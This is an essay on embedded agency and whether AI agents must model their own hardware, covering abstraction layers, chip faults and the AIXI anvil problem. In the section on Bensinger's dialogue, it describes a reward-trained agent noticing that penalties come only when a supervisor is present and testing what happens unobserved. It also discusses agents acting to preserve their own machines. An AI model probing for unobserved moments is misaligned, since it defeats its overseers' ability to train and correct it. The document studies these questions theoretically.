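# Whether advanced agents must model the physical hardware beneath their own software

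## Agents that run on the machines they reason about

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. To choose well, it needs a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what would follow from its actions. A software agent's surroundings include the physical computer it runs on, which draws power, gives off heat and occasionally makes errors. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI alignment theory that studies reasoning and goal-seeking in principle, ask how much of this computer the world model needs to include.

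People usually describe a computer in one of two ways. The first description, called an abstract machine, gives the computer's states and the rules that lead from each state to the next, and leaves out the physics. In an abstract machine, a program that adds 2 and 2 gets 4 every time, by definition. The second describes an object made of silicon and metal that behaves almost exactly like the abstract machine, almost all of the time.

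### Inside and outside the environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what is peculiar about an agent's position in the world. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can also hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might be. He may not know which game is running, but he knows how each candidate would respond to each button. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game and, for the purpose of playing, he can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom.

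Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no function to feed inputs into, and whichever action she takes is itself a fact about that environment. Both she and her surroundings can change her, for better or worse.

An agent like Alexei is dualistic, or Cartesian: it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Much of the standard theory of rational choice describes such agents, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. An embedded agent, like Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about, and that world carries out its computations. Demski and Garrabrant list four resulting complications: an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of everything else. All of this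 applies literally to software. A program's memories are electric charges in a chip, and the heat from its processor affects the world even though nobody designated it as an output.

An agent smaller than its world can't represent every state of that world separately, however clever it is. Suppose specifying the state of the world takes N bits, and the agent's memory, which is part of the world, has only n. The memory can be in 2^n configurations and the world in 2^N, so each memory configuration must stand for 2^(N−n) world states on average. Modeling itself makes the shortage worse. "An agent can't fit inside its own head," as Demski and Garrabrant put it, because a complete self-model would be as big as the whole agent and leave no room for anything else.

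There are two theoretical exceptions. A world with enough symmetry would allow a perfect compressed description. An agent might also store the true laws of physics and the starting conditions in a small space, but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Neither is much use to an agent that needs to know whether a particular memory cell in its own machine will hold its value overnight.

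The model therefore leaves things out, and the agent or its designers need to choose the right things to omit. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, argues that this choice underlies most problems of embedded agents. Abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, means throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to reliably predict some aspects of it. A street map of New York omits potholes, building facades and water mains, so a visitor can use it to work out how far Times Square is from the Met, but not where to dig for a water main. Physicists ignore the individual particles of a gas, keep a few summary figures such as their number and average energy, and predict the pressure very precisely. An abstraction is therefore good or bad relative to the questions it is used to answer.

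### From switches to programs

Computers are built on an unusually tall stack of abstractions. Agarwal (2007), in *6.002 Circuits and Electronics*, an introductory course at MIT, starts the stack at Maxwell's equations, which govern the electric and magnetic fields in the device and are very hard to calculate with. Engineers therefore restrict themselves to components inside which no charge builds up and around which the magnetic flux does not change. One current and one voltage are then enough to describe each component, and a light bulb can be treated as a resistor, for which voltage equals current times resistance. Maxwell's equations still hold in full, but engineers choose to build only things for which this simpler description works.

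The next step up is the switch, which in a modern chip is a transistor. A high voltage on its control terminal lets current pass between its other two terminals, and a low voltage blocks it. Agarwal places two switches in a row between an output wire and ground, and connects the same wire through a resistor to the power supply. If either switch is open, the wire has no path to ground and stays at the supply voltage. If both are closed, the wire's voltage drops to zero. If 1 stands for high voltage and 0 for low, the output is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. This is a NAND gate (short for "not and"), and engineers can build every other logical operation out of NAND gates.

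The logic designer receives a truth table with four rows from the layer below. The output depends only on the present inputs, so designers "do not have to care about what is inside a gate", in the words of the course slides by Agarwal and Lang (2007). This guarantee holds only if voltages stay within a low band, which counts as 0, or a high band, which counts as 1. A noise margin absorbs small disturbances. The circuit's behavior is undefined between the bands, in what Agarwal calls the forbidden region.

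Wentworth uses the same gate as an example of an abstraction that holds only approximately. The gate treats both 0.01 V and 0.02 V as logical zero. The abstraction deliberately discards the difference between them, which isn't needed to use the truth table. In rare cases, however, noise in the wires causes an incorrect output. The output then depends on voltage details that the abstraction discarded, so the truth table doesn't predict it.

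Gates and a clock, which introduces time, make up memories, adders and eventually whole processors. Above these is the instruction set, the list of elementary operations a programmer can use; most commercial processors today implement either x86 or ARM. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) gave this layer its modern form. It used "architecture" to mean the machine as the programmer sees it, separate from the physical implementation. The six models in IBM's line differed in circuitry and, by a factor of 50, in performance, but any valid program that ran on one was to run on any other with the necessary storage and devices. To be valid, a program's logic could not depend implicitly on how long anything took, and a program that violated the manual might give different results on different models. The designers also considered thorough built-in checking for hardware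 malfunction imperative in every system.

Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, defines the instruction-set layer precisely. An architecture is a set of states, each giving the contents of memory and registers, and a function that maps each state to the next by executing one instruction. The processor's internal design, its microarchitecture, is a second state machine, which advances one clock cycle at a time. Each of its states has an architectural part and a remainder, which includes caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) and the circuits that predict what the program will do next. Simpler processors, those that complete at most one instruction per cycle, are correct if they meet two conditions. The architectural part must change only when an instruction completes, and the sequence of architectural states at those moments must be exactly the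 one the instruction set prescribes.

That is a strong guarantee, and engineers can try to prove that a design meets it. But the guarantee compares two abstract machines, so a proof of it doesn't show whether a given chip behaves like either one.

Programming languages and operating systems come higher up. To a program, Linux is a set of system calls, and an agent's own software usually sits above that. Chung, Hayatpur and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Critical Abstraction for Software*, observe that people design the levels in computing rather than discover them, and judge them by how well they capture the intended behavior. A chip therefore differs from the gas in Wentworth's example, which follows the gas laws without anyone's help. The chip matches its truth tables because its makers chose the voltages and tested the parts, and it keeps doing so as long as conditions stay within what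 they planned for.

### Several descriptions of one thing

An agent well educated in computing would have all of these descriptions at once. Together they would form a multi-level world model, a set of models of the same thing at different levels of detail. Demski and Garrabrant picture such a model as a collection of Bayes nets (diagrams of which quantities influence which, with probabilities attached). Because its processing power is limited, the agent has to rely mostly on the less accurate nets and decide when to switch to a more accurate one. Standard probability theory gives little guidance on when to switch. The levels also don't line up perfectly, so the agent has to translate between them. A contradiction between two levels may be harmless, since the coarser one is known to be an approximation, or it may be a sign that one of them needs serious revision.

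Two programs that use the same instruction on the same chip may need different descriptions of it, depending on their purpose. For example, a payroll program can treat multiplication as an instruction that returns a product. HACL\*, a library of formally verified cryptographic code, also assumes that multiplying two integers takes the same time whatever the integers are. *Granite* (2026), a paper on verifying hardware against assumptions of this kind, points out that this is false on some ARM and i386 machines. The payroll program can ignore this, but a program that multiplies by a secret key may reveal part of the key to anyone who can time it, even though every product it computes is correct.

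Recognizing that moment is harder than having the finer description available, because the coarse model has no state for the event that would break it. An agent that represents its memory only as a list of stored values cannot represent a cell losing its charge. It needs a prompt from outside the model, such as a disagreement between two results that should agree, or a learned rule about when the coarse model fails.

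Programmers have long known this problem, which Joel Spolsky named on the blog Joel on Software in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002): "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." Spolsky's main example is TCP, the internet protocol that delivers messages intact and in order over a network that loses and scrambles them. TCP works very well until the network cable is cut. Someone who has learned only the top layer is then stuck, so in Spolsky's view abstractions save programmers time working but not time learning what lies underneath. Spolsky generalizes from experience and gives no failure rates. Most of the examples involve slowness and broken connections between pieces of software, and none involves a processor that computes incorrectly.

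### Where the hardware shows through

A hardware leak occurs when physical effects make a computer do or reveal something that its abstract description does not include. There are three kinds of hardware leak.

Random errors affect whatever the program is doing at the time. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to New Jersey lost altitude sharply, and several passengers were hurt (University of Surrey, *Expert comment*, 2025). Airbus (2025) later announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the aircraft's flight controls.

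Other errors occur only under a particular pattern of use. In Rowhammer, a program that accesses the same rows of a memory chip many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighboring rows that it never accessed.

Finally, a computer that makes no errors can still leak information through the time its operations take or through its electromagnetic emissions. Reineke describes a simple processor on which a division takes one clock cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1 and 32 cycles otherwise, so an observer with a good enough clock can tell whether a secret divisor is one of those two values.

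An agent would need a lower-level model of the machine to foresee a flipped bit than to foresee a timing leak. Timing leaks appear in a cycle-by-cycle model of the processor, which is more detailed than the instruction set but still abstract. They don't break the instruction set's guarantee, which never covered time. Reineke therefore proposes to repair the abstraction by adding a "leakage contract" that lists what each instruction may reveal. For the simple processor, the list has one entry, the divisor. Programmers could then write secure code without studying how the processor works internally. A flipped bit does break the guarantee, and no cycle-by-cycle model has a rule that produces one. To foresee it, the agent's model has to include some physics, or at least a probability that the rules will fail.

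People disagree about whether an advanced agent needs a physical description of the computers it runs on and deals with. One view is that an agent that models computers only as abstract machines will systematically overlook physical effects and make predictable mistakes wherever those effects matter. The other is that real computers match their abstract descriptions so closely that the abstract model is adequate in all but marginal cases.

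## What the claim says and what counts as a hardware error

The statement that an advanced agent must model its hardware can mean at least four things, depending on what the model is for.

The prediction claim is that an agent without a physical model of computers will sometimes predict their behavior wrongly. The planning claim is that it will choose worse actions, because it overlooks something it could do to a machine or something that could go wrong with one. The self-trust claim is that an agent that assumes its reasoning runs on a perfect machine will be too confident in its conclusions, because it has no reason to allow for errors. The safety claim is about the people who build the agent, who may want to make a safety argument, a structured case from evidence and stated assumptions that the system will not cause a given harm. They can hardly do this without saying what happens when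 the hardware fails, which requires a physical model somewhere, though perhaps only in their own analysis.

Any of these can be true without the others. An agent that schedules deliveries may fail to foresee one flipped bit a year without its plans ever getting worse. An agent that repairs servers might predict faults in other machines very well and still treat its own arithmetic as infallible. Designers might prefer an agent that knows nothing about its hardware, because such an agent could not plan to tamper with that hardware.

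### How much modeling

People also use the word "model" for very different amounts of knowledge. The most demanding kind of model simulates the physics, including the voltage on every wire and the charge in every memory cell. Engineers simulate small circuits this way, but an agent could not simulate the whole machine it runs on, because it cannot hold a complete model of itself.

A much simpler option is to keep the abstract machine and give each step an error rate p. The agent still expects a multiplication to return the product, but with probability 1 − p instead of 1. If errors are independent, all n steps are correct with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is about np when np is small. If p is one in 10^15, the chance of at least one error in a trillion steps is about one in a thousand.

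A hardware error rate depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, gave wrong answers to certain divisions. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, counts 1,738 faulty pairs at single precision, a format that stores 23 binary digits after the point. There are 2^46 possible pairs of these digit strings, about 70 trillion, so a program that picks pairs at random hits a faulty one about once in 40 billion divisions. At double precision the rate is one in 9 billion. Pratt notes that these figures assume random data, and that the data in real programs aren't random. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip's circuitry, reports that Intel estimated a typical user would run into the problem once every 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, suggested that it could happen every few days. The errors also weren't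 independent, because a program that repeatedly divided the same faulty pair got a wrong answer every time.

The least demanding kind of model is knowing only that a lower level exists and can be investigated. An agent with this model doesn't know the hardware's voltages or error rate. It knows that "the processor multiplies" describes a physical object, that the description may not always hold, and that it could learn more from a manual, a diagnostic test or an engineer. Most people understand their own computers this way. Someone who thinks abstract models are adequate can easily allow an agent this much knowledge, which makes the disagreement much smaller.

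### The two arguments

The argument for blind spots has four premises:

1. Some of the things an agent can do, and some of the ways it can go wrong, are physical.
2. A model of computers as abstract machines leaves these out.
3. Some of them affect whether the agent reaches its goals.
4. Experience will not correct the omission.

If all four hold, the agent will keep making the same kinds of mistake, and an outsider who knows some physics could predict them.

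Nobody disputes that physical options and errors exist; Rowhammer is an example of both. A model of the computer as an abstract machine leaves them out by definition, but few real agents would have only that model. A language model trained on internet text has been trained on descriptions of Rowhammer, though it may or may not apply that knowledge to the machine it runs on. How much it matters to leave out physical options and errors depends on the agent's work. The relevant evidence covers plans that fail because of physical effects, attacks that succeed by exploiting them, and automated searches that find them by accident.

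The argument for adequacy is shorter:

1. Engineering keeps departures from the abstract machine rare.
2. Rare departures cost little.
3. An agent that meets a departure can learn of it.

It follows that the abstract model is good enough except at the margins.

The physics of logic gates explains why departures should be rare, and counts of wrong results in large groups of computers show how rare they are. A rare fault can still matter, because the expected loss is the fault's probability times the loss it causes, and some losses are very large. Rarity also depends on how someone picks the inputs. The Pentium's bad pairs were rare among random divisions, but once people had published examples, any owner could produce an error at will. An attacker looks for such cases on purpose. A search under strong optimization pressure, meaning one that compares many options and keeps only those that score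 best, might also find them if a faulty result happened to score well.

The two arguments directly contradict each other only on learning. A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a starting probability, its prior, and then shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predict its observations best. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Over any length of time, this loss exceeds that of a given hypothesis h by at most −log π(h), where π(h) is the prior of h. Suppose the agent gives a prior of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that its memory occasionally loses a bit, at some definite rate. Its total loss will then be at most about 10 bits higher than if it had believed this from the start. If the prior is zero, there is no such limit, and no observation can raise the probability, because each update multiplies the probability by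 some number, which leaves it at zero.

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what can go wrong when the truth is not among a learner's hypotheses. The learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may misidentify what causes what. The pessimistic premise about experience is therefore right for an agent that has ruled out hardware faults from the start, but too strong for one that assigns them even a small probability. The second agent still needs evidence to learn from, and a silent error, a wrong result that no check reports, may provide none.

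### What makes a physical event an error

Both arguments rely on the idea of a departure or an error, which is hard to define because electrons in a faulty chip obey the same physical laws as electrons in a working one.

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a version of this problem in the *Philosophical Investigations*. Once we know how a machine is built, its future movements seem completely determined, but Wittgenstein asks of the parts, "do we forget the possibility of their bending, breaking off, melting"? Often we do, because we are using the machine, or a drawing of it, as a symbol for one particular way of moving. Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, argues that Wittgenstein, who had trained as an engineer, was thinking of cranks and pistons, not computers. The engineer Franz Reuleaux had made the study of mechanisms independent of ordinary mechanics by treating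 the rigidity of the parts as a rule instead of an observation. A theory of this kind doesn't cover a crank that bends, so the bending doesn't refute it. Abstract machines work the same way, so the comparison with computers is fair even if Wittgenstein never intended it.

Saul Kripke made the comparison explicitly in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein and in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs the argument from a transcript of the lecture. Kripke was arguing against the theory that mental states are like the states of a program that the brain runs, but his argument applies to any computer.

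Suppose everyone says that a machine multiplies. It will sometimes malfunction and will eventually break down for good, so its outputs won't match multiplication in every case. They also fit other functions equally well, such as Burgess's invented "nultiplication", which gives the product for inputs below some enormous number N and zero otherwise. Nobody will ever give the machine an input that large, so its outputs will never show which of the two functions it computes. We can't settle the question by saying that it would give the product if nothing went wrong, because "going wrong" means failing to do what it should, and to know what it should do we must already know which program it is running.

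On this view, malfunction is at best a physical fact about an object and a program together, not a physical property of the object alone. The object is malfunctioning only relative to the program we take it to be running and, strictly, to how we read its physical states as symbols. A full list of what the machine would do under every condition doesn't supply the standard Kripke wants. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the fact in question has to determine what answer someone ought to give, and a list of dispositions only describes what answer they would give.

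In "Intentional Systems" (1971) and later work, Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, a person works out the computer's next state from its present state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the person ignores the physics and assumes that the computer will do what its program prescribes. From the intentional stance, the person treats the computer as an agent that wants to win and expects it to make a good move. The design stance takes much less work than the physical stance, but it fails if a part breaks. The intentional stance takes even less work, but it also relies on the program being good at chess. People usually drop to a lower stance because something has malfunctioned. If the screen stays dark, for example, they check whether the computer is plugged in.

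This describes well how people use several models of one machine, and it fits the idea of an agent that knows only that a lower level exists. It works best for obvious failures. If the computer plays a legal but odd move, the player may suspect a deep plan, a weak program or a flipped bit, and cannot tell which from the board.

### One pair of numbers

Suppose a chip multiplies correctly except for one pair of numbers, for which it always gives the same wrong answer. Is an agent on this chip running its program incorrectly, or is it correctly running a slightly different program?

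The Pentium was a real chip of nearly this kind. It did division one step at a time, as in school long division, and looked up each digit of the answer in a table with 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have contained a 2 contained a 0. The method can correct a digit that is slightly off, but not a 0 in place of a 2. Every transistor still switched as its wiring required. Thomas Nicely, a number theorist, noticed the fault in 1994, when three different Pentiums gave the same wrong value for 1/824633702441 and older computers gave the right one. Comparing the Pentiums only with each other would not have revealed the fault. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent checks fail together.

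In *The Importance of Miscomputation*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses the Pentium as an example of a computer that computes wrongly, and argues that a good theory of computation must allow for such cases. On some theories, a system computes a function whenever some mapping links its physical states to the steps of the computation. These theories can't allow for miscomputation, because some mapping will fit whatever the system does. On Piccinini's own theory, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to compute something, and mechanisms can fail to perform their functions.

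Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero, building on a distinction Alan Turing made, separate errors of functioning, in which a component fails while the machine is running, from errors of design. The Pentium's error was one of design, although people disagree about where it entered. Intel blamed a script that left out five entries while transferring the table to the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* reports a microscope examination that found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that suggests someone had drawn a boundary of the table in the wrong place. If so, the table was wrong before anyone transferred it. The finished chip behaves the same way under both accounts.

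Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, would say that an agent on the imaginary chip is correctly running a different program. Dewhurst considers an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Its sensitivity to voltage drifts until it outputs 1 when either input is 1. The gate may well be broken, but it now correctly computes OR. It can only follow the rule built into its physical structure, because it has no access to its designer's intentions. Dewhurst accepts that there are hardware faults and design mistakes, but denies that either is a special computational kind of error.

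Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, distinguishes what a system computes from what it should compute. The first depends only on the system's internal structure, while the second depends on something outside it, such as a designer's intention, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. A system miscomputes when the two differ. Tucker argues that it is hard to determine what a broken device does compute under Piccinini's theory, which includes purpose in the definition of computing. Suppose three devices of the same kind should all output 0 for a certain input. One does, another produces 9 volts, which is not a 0, and the last produces nothing. Their shared purpose can't explain why they differ.

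Tucker's account is the most useful for an agent because the agent needs the two facts for different purposes. To predict the imaginary chip, the agent only has to know what the chip does. It can add one line to its abstract model saying that this pair gives that result, and its predictions will then be perfect without any physics. To know whether it can trust a conclusion that used the chip, the agent also has to know the right product.

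Some early Intel 386 processors got some 32-bit multiplications wrong, but only under particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock frequency, because the layout left too little electrical margin for the worst case. The agent could not account for this by adding a line to a multiplication table. It would need some physics or an error rate, as it would for a flipped bit. A hardware error therefore requires the agent to model the hardware only when the same inputs to the abstract machine can lead to different results.

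### Who sets the standard

Kripke's challenge has a simple answer for an ordinary chip, because the designer's specification settles what the chip should do. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, hold that specification and design set the standard for judging any artifact. The Pentium should have followed a published arithmetic standard that requires quotients to be accurate to the last digit, and it did not. Kripke accepts that designers' intentions settle what machines should do, but raises the difficulty for objects that, in his phrase, just fell from the sky. By the designer's specification, the agent on the imaginary chip is running its program badly.

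The reply has limits even for machines with known makers, because a manufacturer can document the bad pair as an exception, and the same chip then conforms to its amended specification. Trained AI systems raise another difficulty. In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) argue that a learned model has no functional specification of its own, because its function emerges from the training data. Nobody wrote down which answer it should give to each question. Hardware errors in such a system can still be defined, because its stored numbers and input fix what the arithmetic should produce, and the processor's specification covers the arithmetic. But a strange answer is weak evidence of a hardware fault, since the learned model might give the same answer on a perfect machine.

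An agent that rewrites its own program is a harder case. Suppose it tests each new version on the chip with the bad pair and keeps whatever works best. It may end up with code that depends on the chip's wrong product for that pair. If a technician then installs a correct chip, the code fails. The maker's specification still identifies the old chip as defective, but it doesn't determine what the agent's program should be.

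When an agent designs its own software, a change to its program is a revision if the agent decided on it and a corruption otherwise. Inspecting the program can't settle which it is. If a flipped bit changes one instruction, the machine runs the changed program perfectly, and nothing in the program marks the change as an accident. The agent's stored intentions are not a reliable standard either, because they are kept in the same memory as the program and a fault can alter them too.

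Simplicity offers some help in identifying errors. "Multiply" is a shorter rule than "multiply, except for this pair", so the exception looks like the mistake. Burgess reports Kripke's objection that nobody has worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Simplicity is still some practical evidence, but it is weaker for an agent that has tuned its own code, because the agent may have added many odd exceptions on purpose. A dated copy of the program and of the reasons for each change would be better evidence, if it were stored where neither the agent's revisions nor its hardware faults could alter it. Without such a copy, the agent may notice that two versions of itself disagree but be unable to tell which contains the error.

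## Formal agents that leave out their own hardware

A physical processor can fail in many ways, but AIXI, the best-known definition of an ideal agent, includes none of them. Marcus Hutter published it in 2000. Nobody can build it, because running it would take unlimited computing power. That is also why researchers study it, since any mistake AIXI makes can't be due to a lack of computing power.

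### How AIXI predicts and chooses

On each turn, AIXI outputs an action, and its environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward, together called a percept. AIXI's hypotheses about the environment are computer programs that read the actions so far and print percepts.

AIXI predicts using a method from Ray Solomonoff, which *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−k), where k is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. After each turn, AIXI discards every program that would have printed something other than the percept it received. To predict the next percept, it takes each possibility and adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print it. If only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter has a probability of 80% and the longer 20%.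 Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data.

AIXI then uses the predictions to choose. Suppose two turns remain. It scores each possible first action a₁ like this:

score(a₁) = Σ P(e₁ | a₁) × [r₁ + max Σ P(e₂ | a₁, e₁, a₂) × r₂]

The sums run over the possible percepts e₁ and e₂, which contain the rewards r₁ and r₂, and "max" picks the best second action a₂ for each e₁. The probabilities P come from the weighted programs, given everything that has happened so far. AIXI outputs the action with the highest score. Each additional turn adds another "max" and another sum to the formula. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI more compactly as the optimal policy in the weighted mixture of environments, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.

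AIXI's formalism leaves out the hardware by using a "max" operator to choose actions. The programs in its model assign probabilities only to percepts, and the actions come from outside all of them. When AIXI scores today's action, it assumes that it will pick the best available action tomorrow, and no program can change that assumption. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as assuming that the policy is "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment".

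AIXI can't find itself among its hypotheses either, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. Limiting its computing power doesn't solve this. Soares considers a predictor that, like a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl, examines only programs up to a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn. Examining them all takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so any world that contains it must also run for more than t steps. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to its own existence and can never learn otherwise.

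### The anvil problem

If a robot that somehow runs AIXI dropped an anvil on the case that holds its processor, the computation would end. But when AIXI evaluates this action, the turn after the impact is like any other in the formula, so a program outputs a percept and AIXI responds with the best action. Some programs may simulate the steel, the gravity and the crushed case in perfect detail, but AIXI's actions still come from outside the simulation, so it has no hypothesis in which the anvil destroys the process that chooses its actions.

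AIXI does have hypotheses about the symptoms of being hit by an anvil. A program can print a black image and zero reward on every turn after the impact, whatever AIXI does. In a comment on Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), V_V describes a more elaborate program that ignores all of AIXI's actions after the first and hands control to a simulated agent inside the world. If the first action drops an anvil on the simulated agent, the rewards stop.

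AIXI can even represent an end to its experience, so critics are wrong when they say, as they often do, that it must believe it is immortal. Some programs run forever without printing the next percept, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter treat the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends. No reward follows an ending, so if rewards are never negative, an ending is at least as bad as any other continuation.

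Whether the robot drops the anvil depends on how much weight it gives each program. Suppose it earns one point per turn and has ten turns left. In one program, dropping the anvil does no lasting harm and earns an extra point. In another, every reward after the impact is zero. Both programs fit the past. Dropping the anvil is worth 11 points under the harmless program and nothing under the deadly one, while leaving it alone is worth 10 under either. The robot therefore drops it if the harmless program's probability is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the deadly program is three bits longer than the harmless one, the harmless one has a probability of 8/9, and the robot leaves the anvil alone. If it is four bits longer, that probability is 16/17, and the robot drops the anvil.

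### Would better prediction help?

Bensinger argues that AIXI will not learn to avoid such accidents, however well it predicts. The essay is a dialogue in which Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, proposes a series of fixes.

Xia first suggests a scanner that passes over the robot's transistors and feeds their states to AIXI as percepts, so that AIXI can learn how its body and its computations are related. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings very well, but the extra percepts wouldn't change how it calculates its future actions, which it would still treat as following from its present memories by the usual rule.

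Xia next suggests training the robot by having a supervisor lower its reward a little whenever it approaches a cliff or lifts an anvil. Bensinger has several objections. AIXI learns what its supervisors consider dangerous, so it won't fear a hazard they overlook. It may suspect there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff and accept a small penalty to find out. It will also notice that penalties come only when someone's hand is near the button, and a good Bayesian would test what happens when nobody is there.

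Finally, Xia proposes adding programs that halt, to represent death. Bensinger answers that a special rule for halting makes a program longer, and that nothing in the robot's past favors the longer program. Xia points out that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, AIXI would readily predict 2 and then zeros forever. But a robot's history is a complex mix of images and rewards in which every run of zeros has ended so far, so Bensinger doubts that the shortest program that reproduces it would predict permanent zeros after a fall.

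People learn about death largely by watching it happen to others. Bensinger thinks AIXI could not do so, because it has no hypothesis that puts it in the same class as the machines it sees. Another commenter adds that if two AIXI robots stood side by side and an anvil crushed one, the other would only receive a new percept. One of AIXI's hypotheses simulates a human scientist who understands the danger. AIXI would follow the scientist's advice only if that program had a high weight, and shorter programs may match AIXI's observations up to the anvil and then make different predictions.

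Bensinger is right that better prediction can't put the processor into the formula, because by definition prediction determines only the percepts. The argument about program lengths is weaker because it is informal. In the example above, one bit decided what the robot did, and the choice of programming language can change program lengths by far more than that. A commenter called Cyan suspects that the lengths are ordered the other way, because a program that has learned how cameras and motors break would need an extra clause to exempt one particular box. Another commenter replies that every useful program already treats that box as special, because its percepts and actions are the ones AIXI deals with. Nobody in the discussion proves either claim. Bensinger accepts that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death.

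### Hutter's reply

Hutter's own answer is known only second-hand, from a comment by Cole Wyeth on Bensinger's essay. Wyeth, who later wrote the 2025 paper with Hutter, called his account a rough summary and said he could not claim to predict how Hutter would respond to the dialogue. According to Wyeth, Hutter thinks the anvil problem won't matter in practice, because an agent builds a model of itself by watching itself act. For example, a robot writing on paper sees the words appear and its own hand holding the pen. The short programs that explain these images will model a hand, an arm and the cables behind them. AIXI would therefore come to model its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its action bits.

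Another example from the same discussion supports the reply. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines that are in different cities and share all their data. Whenever a machine breaks, AIXI can no longer observe or act in that city. After a few such losses, it has ordinary evidence that breakdowns are harmful, and it can protect the remaining machines without any concept of self.

The reply makes it plausible that AIXI would look after its body, though it relies on examples rather than a proof. For hardware errors, the exception is the important part, because the processor and its memory produce and store the action bits.

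AIXI can model some faults in its own hardware as facts about the world. If crossed wires make the left arm move whenever AIXI commands the right, a short program can describe a world that responds to commands that way. An overheated processor that outputs a random action once in a thousand turns looks the same from outside as an arm that fails to follow commands once in a thousand turns, so AIXI could learn the rate and keep away from cliff edges. But AIXI cannot describe a future turn on which it calculates from a false record of the past, because the history in the formula is by definition what happened.

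AIXI also has trouble even when hardware works perfectly. In a game Soares invented, an agent can easily take one prize from a box of ten, or it can take all ten by working out the code that opens the box, which requires a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The best choice therefore depends on how hot the agent's processor gets while it works out the code. Hutter's framework cannot express this game, because the environment receives only the agent's action and not the heat of the computation that led to it.

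### Predicting actions along with percepts

The obvious remedy is to treat actions the same way as percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that does this, called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses predict the entire sequence of actions and percepts as if one process had generated both. Critics had assumed this would fail, but apparently nobody had analyzed it in detail.

The test case is a very simple environment in which the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. To predict the rewards, joint AIXI only has to learn that every second bit repeats the one before it. Yet for some sequences of actions, its predictions never converge to the correct rewards, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards approaches zero. Ordinary AIXI can't fail this way because its hypotheses include the program that copies each action as the reward. That program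 predicts every reward perfectly, which limits AIXI's total loss.

The cause is the missing probability, which represents the end of the history. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a normalized version, which divides the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their total so that they add up to 1. They show that this version eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts keep coming. So in the copying environment, the original joint AIXI keeps assigning too much probability to the sequence stopping, rather than continuing to expect the wrong bit. This error is almost the opposite of believing that it is immortal.

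The failure may never occur in practice. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions because AIXI's real choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, and because they had no useful guarantee about those choices. The action sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable. If a joint AIXI settled into always outputting 1, the rewarded action, its action sequence would be computable and it would learn to predict that sequence. Nobody knows whether its policy leads to that sequence or to one that causes the failure. Nobody knows whether the normalized version can learn environments with randomness either, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

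Joint AIXI can at least represent a failure in its future choices, for example with a hypothesis that all its actions after the anvil falls are zeros. But this hardly affects its plans, because it still scores actions with the same "max", which assumes that it will choose well later even if its hypotheses predict that it won't. Its predictions about its actions matter only indirectly, because each action it takes shifts weight toward the programs that predicted that action.

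Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, optimizes only its next action and predicts its later ones, whereas AIXI maximizes over all of them. It is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. If it predicts that dropping an anvil on its processor will make the processor produce nonsense, it gives that action a lower score. It can make this prediction only if its hypotheses include the faulty policy.

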